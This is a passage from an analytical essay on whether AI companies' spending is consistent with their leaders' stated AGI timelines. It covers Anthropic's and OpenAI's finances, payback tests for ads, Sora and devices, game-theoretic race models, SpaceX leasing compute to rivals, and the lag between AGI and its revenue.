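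Over a longer period, Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute bill. Compute cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of it a year later. The delay in buying data centers explains this better than the underinvestment Patel might see, because Anthropic had to reserve much of its 2026 capacity when its sales were a small fraction of what they later became. Its compute spending has still grown about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, Anthropic will be spending at a rate of $100 billion a year by about spring 2027, the early end of the range that Patel guessed and Amodei called too low.

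### How short of money Anthropic is

Every additional sale would help determine how much Anthropic could train if the company were short of cash, but it does not appear to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and concludes that it "has spent very little money". Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, because the notes had risen in value with the company. Operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over the same six months, helped by the timing of payments.

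AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had total commitments of $895.4 billion, of which it owed $70 billion over the following twelve months under contracts it had already signed. Anthropic had almost twice the cash it needed for that year's payments. Franzen notes that it had also at times sought more computing capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply, so money was not always what limited its purchases. An extra $1 billion of sales in autumn 2026 would therefore not have bought an extra $1 billion of chips, at least not soon.

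This counts against the most literal version of the revenue reply, since a company with $131 billion in cash does not need a side business to pay for this year's electricity. But investors gave it much of that money because its sales were growing, and they would give less if the growth stopped. The cash would also run out quickly without revenue or new funding. If compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its third-quarter level, compute alone would cost nearly $90 billion over the next twelve months and use up the $131 billion in about fifteen.

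A company needs revenue even more once it has signed contracts based on its growth. Kahn reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had to expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments. At the time, about 80% of its sales came from customers who paid according to usage, many of whom could leave at short notice. If sales fall, a company can find it harder to raise money, which can reduce sales further.

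Anthropic's prospectus also gives the goal the money is meant to serve, a country of geniuses in a data center. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as having AI improve its successors, because the company expects to lose to rivals otherwise. The amended version warns that Anthropic may "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so these statements deserve somewhat more weight than a remark on a podcast. But lawyers also list remote dangers in such documents to protect the company, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to reach the threshold imminently.

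### OpenAI depends more on its investors

OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its largest shareholders.

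| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating loss | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.84 |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | $20.9 billion | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.03 |

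Revenue from customers covered only about 38% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, and investors and lenders covered the rest. Anthropic was in a similar position in early 2025 but got out of it within a year by selling to businesses. OpenAI had far more users who paid nothing. When a company's revenue falls short of its costs, new revenue is worth more than the cash itself because it gives investors a reason to keep funding the shortfall.

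The reply that revenue buys compute is therefore stronger for OpenAI, which launched the ads and the video app, than for Anthropic. But either product may still have been a poor way to raise money.

### A payback test

Nearly any product brings in some revenue, so the reply needs a limit to explain anything. A reasonable limit is a payback test, under which a product supports the reply only if the net cash it earns, or the financing it attracts, arrives before the leader's stated date for AGI and exceeds the cost of the compute and staff it uses.

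Revenue often has to arrive before the AGI date to buy useful compute. Cash meant to pay for a new data center has to arrive a year or two beforehand. Later cash can still rent compute at short notice, but at the higher prices Anthropic paid in the third quarter. Those prices are also a better measure of what a product's chips cost when compute is scarce, since the company could have used the same chips for research. Financing counts only if investors would not have provided it anyway.

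Leaders are uncertain when AGI will arrive, so the test should use probabilities. Amodei's February estimates roughly match a hazard rate of 25% a year. With that rate and the same 8% discount rate as before, a product that nets $1 billion a year starting today is worth about $3 billion in cash before AGI. If it starts earning in a year, it is worth about $2.2 billion, and if it starts in three years, about $1.1 billion. A leader who expects AGI soon should strongly prefer products that earn money immediately.

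Anthropic's main business brings in far more than it spends on serving and winning customers. In the first half of 2026, it brought in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. The remaining $10.7 billion is slightly more than the $9.7 billion that research cost, although the categories may overlap somewhat. Customers in effect paid for nearly all the research, while investors' money remained unspent.

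### Advertising

Ads in ChatGPT can bring in revenue quickly because OpenAI already had the app and a large audience, and was already paying for the compute to answer free users' questions. An ad beside an answer adds income without requiring a new model or much more inference. The main drawbacks are spending on staff and software for advertisers, and losing any users who leave because they trust the assistant less, which was Hassabis's worry.

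Ads may not earn enough to matter. An ad business that netted $1 billion a year would have covered about 5% of OpenAI's 2025 operating loss, and it would need to net more than $3 billion to pay for a tenth of that year's costs. But even a small ad business might persuade investors that free users will eventually be profitable, which could attract more financing than the ads earn.

So a sincere leader of OpenAI would have had good reason to launch ads, which is a reasonable answer to Hassabis's question about why OpenAI would bother. If that reason raises the sincere company's probability of launching ads in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.75, seeing the ads lowers an observer's confidence in the leader's sincerity only from 50% to about 48%.

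However, this defense requires AGI to be some way off. OpenAI announced the ads at about the time Altman was speaking of AGI as already arriving, and Brockman has since said he believes the company has reached it. If AGI is already here, no new product can pay for the compute to build it. OpenAI would then have to say that ads pay for running its existing models or for a later goal, such as superintelligence. Both are plausible, but critics could fairly ask when OpenAI expects to reach the new goal before accepting that ads will help it do so in time.

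### Sora

Altman defended Sora on much the same grounds in October 2025. He wrote on X that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort went into AGI. He added that it was also nice to show people new products that make them smile, and hopefully make some money given how much compute the company needs.

The financial part of this defense is weak. Unlike an ad beside an existing answer, every Sora video used substantial additional compute. The $20 subscription that paid for clips also included ChatGPT's other paid features, so Sora added revenue only from customers who would not otherwise have subscribed. Most users of a free video feed would have cost the company money.

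Sora had a better chance of passing the test through the financing it attracted. In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for use in Sora. More than four million people would have to subscribe at $20 a month for a full year to bring in that much, before subtracting the cost of generating their videos. But a promised investment can buy compute only once the money arrives, and OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, about six months after launching the app.

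The app closed so soon that subscriptions very probably did not repay its costs. The launch may still have been rational, because a company can reasonably try a product that has a small chance of becoming as popular as ChatGPT. If OpenAI thought Sora had a one-in-ten chance of netting $5 billion a year, starting immediately, the attempt would have been worth up to about $1.5 billion at a hazard rate of 25%. A company that is short of chips should also be quick to close a product that uses many of them and earns little. But a company with no interest in AGI would close an unprofitable product too, so the closure is weak evidence of what Altman believed.

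The other part of his defense was that people enjoy new products. This may well be true, and a leader who expects AGI soon could still want to entertain people in the meantime. But that reason is unrelated to revenue, so it doesn't help show that Sora was funding AGI.

### Consumer devices

The payback test is hardest for hardware to pass. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a device startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in stock. A new device needs design work, suppliers, factories and inventory before the first customer pays anything. At a hazard rate of 25%, a device that went on sale three years after the purchase would have to net nearly $6 billion a year from its first day to repay the purchase price before AGI, and more to cover development costs.

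For a leader who privately puts the hazard rate at 5%, the same purchase breaks even at about $1.25 billion a year. The two leaders differ much more over a device than over ads, because ads start earning sooner. Buying a hardware company is therefore stronger evidence against belief in a short timeline. A sincere leader might still buy one because a device would bring in new users and impress investors long before it went on sale. But those investors were already willing to fund OpenAI for its models, and it would be hard to show how much of their money was due to a device.

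OpenAI also paid for io in shares, so the purchase did not directly use cash that could have bought chips. But a leader who expects AGI to make OpenAI vastly more valuable within a few years should think its shares are underpriced and be reluctant to pay with them. OpenAI faces the same problem whenever it sells shares to buy compute, but compute can at least bring AGI closer.

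## Spending because rivals spend

A company with plenty of money still has to decide how much of it to spend on chips. The rivalry reply is that this decision depends largely on how much its competitors spend.

### A two-firm game

Suppose two AI companies each choose between spending heavily on compute and holding back, without knowing what the other will do. These invented payoffs show what one company gets in each case.

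| The company | Its rival | Payoff if AGI is near | Payoff if AGI is far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Spends | Holds back | 6 | 5 |
| Holds back | Spends | 0 | 0 |
| Spends | Spends | 2 | 1 |

If AGI is near, spending gives a company a payoff of 6 rather than 4 when its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 when its rival spends. If AGI is far, the payoffs in those two cases are 5 rather than 4 and 1 rather than 0. Spending is better in every case, so both companies spend regardless of what their leaders believe about AGI. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an outsider learns nothing about their timelines from seeing them spend.

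This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even though both would be better off if neither did. The companies end up with 2 or 1 each, when they would have had 4 if both had held back.

Spending because rivals spend can conceal a leader's beliefs about AGI only if spending is worthwhile even for a skeptic. Spending improves the company's position by 2 if AGI is near and by 1 if it is far, so a leader who gives near AGI a probability of *p* expects to gain 1 + *p*. If heavy spending had an extra cost of 1.5, perhaps from expensive loans, only leaders with a *p* above one-half would still spend, and the decision would reveal a good deal about their beliefs.

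Rivalry also explains why companies spend at all better than it explains how much they spend. If companies can buy as much compute as they like, one that believes AGI is near should buy more than one that doesn't, because it expects a larger gain.

### The value of waiting

The game leaves out timing. Companies can often postpone an investment, and economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest later a real option. Suppose a data center costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40, and everyone will know which in a year. A company that builds now gains 10 on average. One that waits will build only if the value is 180, so it has a 50% chance of gaining 80, which is worth about 37 today at a discount rate of 8%.

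Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the two possible values were 220 and 0, building now would still gain 10 on average, but waiting would be worth about 56. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in 1994, as Tan recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026).

A rival can remove the reward for waiting. If another company might take the whole market during the year, building now is better than waiting in the first example once the chance of that exceeds 73%. In the more uncertain example, the chance has to exceed 82%. Grenadier (2002), Weeds (2002), and Huisman and Kort (2003) combined real options with preemption, which means moving early to get ahead of a competitor. Weeds found that enough uncertainty can still lead both firms to wait.

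In both examples, the fear that a rival will reach AGI first is not enough to justify building now. At a hazard rate of 25% a year, the chance that anyone reaches AGI within twelve months is only 22%. To justify building now, a company would also have to expect to lose customers, chip orders or power connections while it waited. The examples overstate the value of waiting, because a year rarely settles as much as they assume and a data center takes another year or two to build. Even so, they suggest that ordinary commercial rivalry, which would exist without AGI, explains much of the hurry.

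### Two models of an AGI race

Tan takes preemption further in a model of two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, receives most of its value *V*. The other gets a share *S*, which Tan expects to be close to zero. More time spent on safety research raises π, the probability that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses *D*, no matter which deployed it.

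leader's payoff = (1 − *S*) × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *S* × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × π), however large *D* is.

For example, let *I* be 10, π 0.8, *D* 200 and *S* zero. A state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. At a value of 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each state would race to deploy despite expecting a loss. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper bound to 112.5 but leaves the lower bound unchanged, so a worse catastrophe does not deter either state.

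This result comes largely from the choice of comparison. A state in the model compares leading with following a rival that has already deployed. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 18. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to accelerate. But Tan also accepts that a state would go back to weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way if it could verify that its rival was not yet able to deploy.

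Uncertainty can restore delay in Weeds's work, but it affects neither threshold in Tan's model. Tan leaves the option value of waiting to later research. The model therefore assumes, more than it demonstrates, that the fear of being beaten outweighs the reward for waiting.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND that Tan discusses, presents a model in which cooperation can be stable. Two countries each choose either a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country on the baseline path has a probability *x*, below one-half, of beating a rival on the accelerated path. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

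A country that accelerates against a restrained rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. When *c* is 10, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. When *c* is 30, mutual restraint is stable, because each country gets 60 under it and would get only 50 by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because it gives each country 30 and a country that slowed down alone would get 10.

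The two models are closer than they seem. If the other country is already accelerating, *c* cancels in the RAND model just as *D* does in Tan's. The models differ mainly on whether a country can count on its rival to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, similarly suggests that accumulating risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

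Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. When *c* is 10 and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if a country earns at least 0.5 more per round by holding back than by racing. At a 25% chance, it has to earn at least 3.3 more. In this version, believing in short timelines does make racing more likely, so racing is some evidence of that belief. But an AI company that holds back probably earns less in the meantime, because it has fewer chips to serve customers with. If so, it would race at either probability, as in the two-firm game.

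### What changes when the players are companies

Both models are about states, and neither is about how much to spend. In Tan's model, the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead, because it hurts the leader and the follower equally, but a company that buys too much compute goes bankrupt alone. The closest thing in the model is a private liability, a penalty that only the leader bears if its system is unsafe. With a liability of 100, the value at which a state prefers to lead rises from 12.5 to 37.5. The fear of bankruptcy can therefore restrain a company even where the fear of a shared disaster would not.

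Second place may also be worth more to a company than the payoff of 0 it receives in the two-firm game. Amodei told Patel that he expected AI to have three or perhaps four main companies, as cloud computing does, rather than a monopoly, because entry is so expensive and the models differ from one another. In Tan's model, a follower's share of one-quarter doubles the threshold to 25, and a share of one-half removes the reason to go first. A leader who shares Amodei's expectation therefore has less reason to panic about a rival's purchases.

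Distrust of rivals works in the other direction. Tan describes a "saviour premium" for players who believe their own system would be safer than a competitor's. If a state puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, the threshold in the same example falls to zero, so the state would rather lead even if AGI had no economic value. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as leaders who have justified racing in this way. Someone with this motive would spend heavily mainly because they took AGI seriously, so their spending is much stronger evidence of that belief than spending to compete for customers.

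### What executives have said about spending too much

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater for Google than the risk of investing too much, because Google could find other uses for any surplus infrastructure. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of spending too little was higher. He worried that superintelligence might be possible in three years when Meta had built as if it would take five.

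Although the two statements sound almost the same, Pichai's reason does not require any belief in AGI, since a company with a large cloud business can rent out servers in a future without it. Zuckerberg's reason depends on a belief about timelines, because preparing for AGI in five years is a worry only for someone who takes seriously the possibility that it will arrive in three.

Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, was more worried about overinvestment in November 2026. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that he told staff that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting the chips out.

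Amodei had made a similar point in February. He asked Patel whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first if its forecast was wrong by only a year. He had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool.

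Amodei in effect denies that spending is always the better choice. Suppose AGI arrives a year late with probability *q*, and the delay would bankrupt every company that bought a trillion dollars of compute. In the near-AGI version of the game, a company that matches its rival then gets 2 × (1 − *q*) on average. If it holds back and the rival fails, it is the only winner and gets 6, so holding back is worth 6*q* on average. Holding back is better once *q* exceeds one-quarter. Amodei's hunch that the country of geniuses is one to three years away implies at least that much doubt about any particular year, so his caution fits his timeline.

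### The spending of the largest companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The annual figure is nearly three times that of two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

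The companies are not spending simply to please shareholders. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that fears about the spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 stock index in late October.

In January the four had planned to spend about $640 billion. Rivalry would explain why they raised their budgets within months of one another, but they would also have done so if all four had seen demand for cloud services grow or had become more confident about AGI. Their combined spending is not evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

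If competition would have produced most of the $720 billion in spending anyway, the sum is weak evidence that corporate leaders sincerely believe in short timelines. Suppose a company would spend this heavily with probability 0.95 if its leaders were sincere and 0.9 if they were not. An observer who was 50% confident of their sincerity should then be only about 51% confident after seeing the company spend.

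Rivalry strengthens Patel's complaint that Anthropic buys too little, since a competitor's purchases are a reason to buy more. Amodei had to answer him by citing the danger of bankruptcy instead. Rivalry also does little to explain OpenAI's advertising, since Google had no ads in Gemini for OpenAI to copy.

### Renting compute to a competitor

A company that spends on compute because it fears its rivals should keep that compute from them, but SpaceX sells Anthropic access to its Colossus data centers. SpaceX disclosed in its stock market prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for this access, as AFP reported in The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. SpaceX had built the data centers to power its own AI models, including its chatbot, Grok. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that Anthropic's later filing raises the price to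 about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for roughly $800 million a month, according to the *Times*. Together, Google and Anthropic would pay about $47 billion a year. Renting compute to them now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, Udinmwen reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

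In the two-firm game, renting chips to a rival that will spend anyway is like holding back and collecting rent. Holding back loses the leader 2 if AGI is near and 1 if it is far, so only a leader who thinks AGI is probably far away would accept a rent worth 1.5. Renting out compute should reveal more about a leader's beliefs than building it does, and it is evidence against the leader expecting AGI soon unless something else explains it.

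One explanation is that SpaceX could not use the chips well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) adds that SpaceX moved the training of Grok to Colossus 2 and left much of the older site idle. A company that cannot use its chips well has reason to rent them out, whatever it believes about AGI.

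But problems at one data center explain less of SpaceX's hosting business as it grows, because they would not lead a company to sign so many leases. The May agreement already covered both sites, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. In September, SpaceX's finance chief announced another hosting deal, worth $1.11 billion a month from December, without naming the customer (The News International, *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer*, 2026).

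Musk may instead have concluded that SpaceX is losing. The *Times* reported that he told staff the company was falling behind and that the money each chip earned mattered most. The number of people at xAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, fell from more than 20 to fewer than five in the year to mid-May. The two-firm game treats the companies as equals, but a company with little chance of winning gains little from running its own chips, even if AGI is very near. If so, the leases show a lack of confidence in Grok rather than in short timelines.

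That is hard to reconcile with Musk's stated reason for competing. He told staff at the coding company Cursor that AI would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to "build the technology before other companies did", according to a report in *The Information* cited in Gizmodo's *Not Used to Losing*. Tan's saviour premium rests on the same reasoning, and a leader who acted on it would be especially reluctant to strengthen a rival. Musk has also said he will "never give up" on AI.

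He could answer that the rent will pay for a later attempt to catch up. He called the Anthropic deal short-term and said SpaceX might take the capacity back. As with ads, the money would have to come in well before AGI. But SpaceX also forecasts $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running, which looks more like a plan to keep renting out capacity.

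SpaceX might not have slowed Anthropic much by refusing to rent it compute, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell compute to Anthropic. The suppliers might all prefer that nobody equip a strong competitor, but one that refuses loses the income while another makes the sale. Still, Anthropic had at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply, so a refusal by SpaceX would probably have hurt it somewhat.

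Google's position is odder, because it has a leading AI lab and is not selling idle chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of the AI chips that Google designs. Yet Google is short enough of compute to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, perhaps for cloud customers who want them. Selling compute is an established business for Google, and it would have good reason to keep a customer as large as Anthropic even if its leaders thought AGI was decades away. It also owns part of Anthropic, so it would share in the gains if Anthropic built AGI first. That stake makes the sale easier to reconcile with a short timeline than SpaceX's leases, though it also means that Google is not treating the race as winner-take-all.

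## The delay between AGI and the revenue it brings

Although a rival's spending gives a company a reason to buy more compute, Amodei's main reason for buying less was that AGI might exist for some time before it earned much. Patel had assumed that a "country of geniuses" would be worth trillions of dollars almost immediately. Amodei was fairly confident about the technology but less sure about the money. He said the trillions might come one or two years after the technology, or even five, though he was skeptical of five. The delay between a technology working and earning large revenue is a diffusion lag, diffusion being economists' term for the spread of a technology through the economy.

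Amodei found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" arrives in 2028 and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions.

### Why the money might come late

Amodei's main example was curing disease. Even if AI could in principle invent every cure, someone would still have to make the biological discoveries, manufacture the drugs and get them through regulators. He said the Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone. Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, but health workers are still trying to eliminate the disease in the most remote places. He called polio the hardest case and did not expect most uses of AI to spread that slowly.

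Patients might wait years for the benefits of AGI, but an AI company could earn money from drug research much sooner, because drug companies pay for research tools while they are still looking for a drug. The delay would matter more if the AI company took a share of the drug's sales instead of charging for its models. Amodei left open how the AI company and the drug company would divide the money.

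His example of office software is closer to Anthropic's business. A developer at a large company can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as easily as one at a startup. But Amodei said startups adopt such tools many months earlier, because a large company first needs approval from its lawyers and security staff. An executive has to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to lower-level managers how 3,000 developers will start using the tool. Delays of months are better evidence for a lag of one or two years than for a lag of five.

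Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do the job. He argued that companies go to the trouble of hiring people all the time, and that an AI worker should be easier to take on because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. Patel still paid people for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript, because AI did that perhaps 70% as well as he wanted and he could not coach it to improve as he would an employee.

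If Patel is right, some of what looks like slow adoption is due to abilities that AI still lacks, and would disappear once AGI arrived. The lag between AGI and its revenue would then be shorter than Amodei thinks, but AGI would be further away, so the trillions in revenue might arrive on the same date either way. A company deciding how much compute to order mostly needs to know that date. A critic who doubts Amodei's AGI forecast also needs to know how much of the wait he expects before AGI and how much after.

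### Adding the two delays

Suppose AGI arrives in one, two or three years, and large revenue follows one, two or five years later. If the dates are equally likely, the lags are too, and the lag does not depend on the date, then all nine combinations are equally likely. The table shows the total wait for large revenue, in years, for each combination.

| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 5 years |
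|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 1 year | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| AGI in 2 years | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| AGI in 3 years | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Large revenue arrives within three years in three of the nine cases, a probability of 1/3. It arrives within five years in six cases, or 2/3, and within eight years in all of them. The average wait is about 4.7 years, compared with two years for AGI.

These numbers largely explain a modest compute order at the start of 2026. That order was for capacity in 2027 or 2028, and large revenue arrives within two years in only one of the nine cases. But the explanation weakens with time. In 2028, a leader who still expected the same dates would be ordering capacity for 2029 and 2030, when large revenue would be about as likely as not, and should order far more.

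The chance of large revenue by early 2030 is 5/9, well below the confidence Amodei expressed. If the five-year lag is impossible, the chance rises to 5/6. His forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030 therefore makes sense only if he thinks the five-year lag is unlikely, and then he can't use it to explain his caution. But he may not need it, because even with lags of only one or two years, the chance of large revenue within two years is just 1/6.

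The lag may also depend on when AGI arrives. An early AGI might take longer to earn money if it catches companies unprepared. In an extreme case, the lag is always five years if AGI arrives in one year, two years if it arrives in two, and one year if it arrives in three. Large revenue then takes six years in the first case and four in the other two, so it never arrives within three years.

The wait affects long-lived assets much more than short-lived ones. The earlier examples were a cluster of chips that lasts five years and an asset that lasts twenty, each costing 100. If each earns its usual return until the large revenue arrives and nothing afterward, the chips are worth about 98 and the twenty-year asset about 46, using the waits in the table and the same 8% discount rate. To break even, the chips need to earn 8% of their usual return after that revenue arrives, while the twenty-year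 asset needs to earn 73%.

The lag can therefore explain a five-year lease, which has a one-in-three chance of expiring before the large revenue arrives. A twenty-year contract would still have at least twelve years left when that revenue arrived, so the buyer needs a reason besides the lag to think the power will still be worth having.

The lag also depends on what counts as AGI. If GPT-6 Astra qualifies, as Brockman believes, the wait for trillions in revenue began by September 2026. A leader who uses Amodei's stricter standard would start counting later and could expect a shorter lag.

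### How fast earlier technologies spread

Past lags have been much longer than five years. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

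Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster, perhaps because it did not require them to rebuild anything, but the switch still took about twenty years even though the seed was plainly better. The programmer Kent Beck writes in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify* that the first hybrid seed company opened in 1926 and that by 1945 farmers had planted 90% of the Corn Belt with hybrid seed.

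In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change their habits and rules.

Amodei told Patel that AI would spread much faster than any previous technology, so he cannot cite a lag of decades to justify caution. Such a lag would be a far stronger reason for caution than a lag of two years, but if he expected it, Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would look reckless.

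Anthropic's revenue has so far grown more as Amodei expected. By his account, it rose from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025, and he guessed that this tenfold growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, and one more quarter of 47% growth would bring it to an annual rate of $100 billion, about what another tenfold year requires. If revenue then tripled every year, Anthropic alone would reach $1 trillion a year by early 2029.

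### What customers have got from AI so far

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be very different from what they produce with it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had just started using an AI tool with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that complete whole assignments alone.

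Developers who used every kind of tool made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and writing code faster does not give them more time to do it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple version of the model where code and review matter equally, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

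Customers may be another bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to find them. They also had no data on software that companies write for internal use, where AI could be helping more.

These results would not apply directly to AGI. A system that can do nearly all intellectual work could both write and review code, which would remove the first bottleneck, but people would still have limited time to try new apps.

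The study also suggests that an AI company can earn a lot before its customers produce much more. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, even though AI had raised software releases by less than a third. Customers billed by usage pay whether or not they release the code. That should shorten the lag for the AI company, at least until customers tire of paying for disappointing results.

Adoption also has plenty of room to grow. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but that Claude covered only 33%. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because the 33% figure excludes other companies' models.

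### Whether AGI would need customers

Patel also questioned whether slow customers would matter. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to use the geniuses, he said, the geniuses would "start their own company." He doubted that clinical trials would delay them for long, since most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and geniuses would presumably choose better drugs. An AI company could also use them for AI research, which requires no outside customers.

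Amodei agreed that trials would go much faster than people are used to, though not infinitely fast. On AI research, he answered that the gains from buying far more compute might not justify the risk of bankruptcy. He did not respond to the idea that the geniuses could start companies.

A company founded by AI would avoid an established firm's approval process, but it would still have to find buyers. It might have a software product within days. However, app marketplaces already have many more products than before, and use of new apps has not increased. In banking or medicine, the company would also need licenses, which regulators do not grant faster to more capable applicants.

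Amodei made a similar argument to Patel's about jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay he published a few weeks before the interview. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei argued that slow adoption would only delay the disruption to jobs, because startups would help cautious companies use AI or else replace them. If startups can do this, they can also buy a lot of AI in the process, which favors the short end of Amodei's range for the lag.

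AI research is a better example of work that needs no customers, but it produces better models rather than cash. The company still has to pay for its data centers, so research solves the problem only if the better models start earning money in time. Physical experiments and other slow steps could also limit research in general. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates that AI's contribution to new ideas will raise labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even if AI advances extremely fast. The paper says this is probably an underestimate because its model omits some of the ways AI research could speed up further automation, and Patel's argument depends on those effects.

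### Forecasts of job losses

If Amodei expects companies to take years to adopt AGI, he should also expect them to take years to replace their staff with it. The delay he predicts would look like an excuse if he used it to explain his compute orders but assumed fast adoption when warning about jobs.

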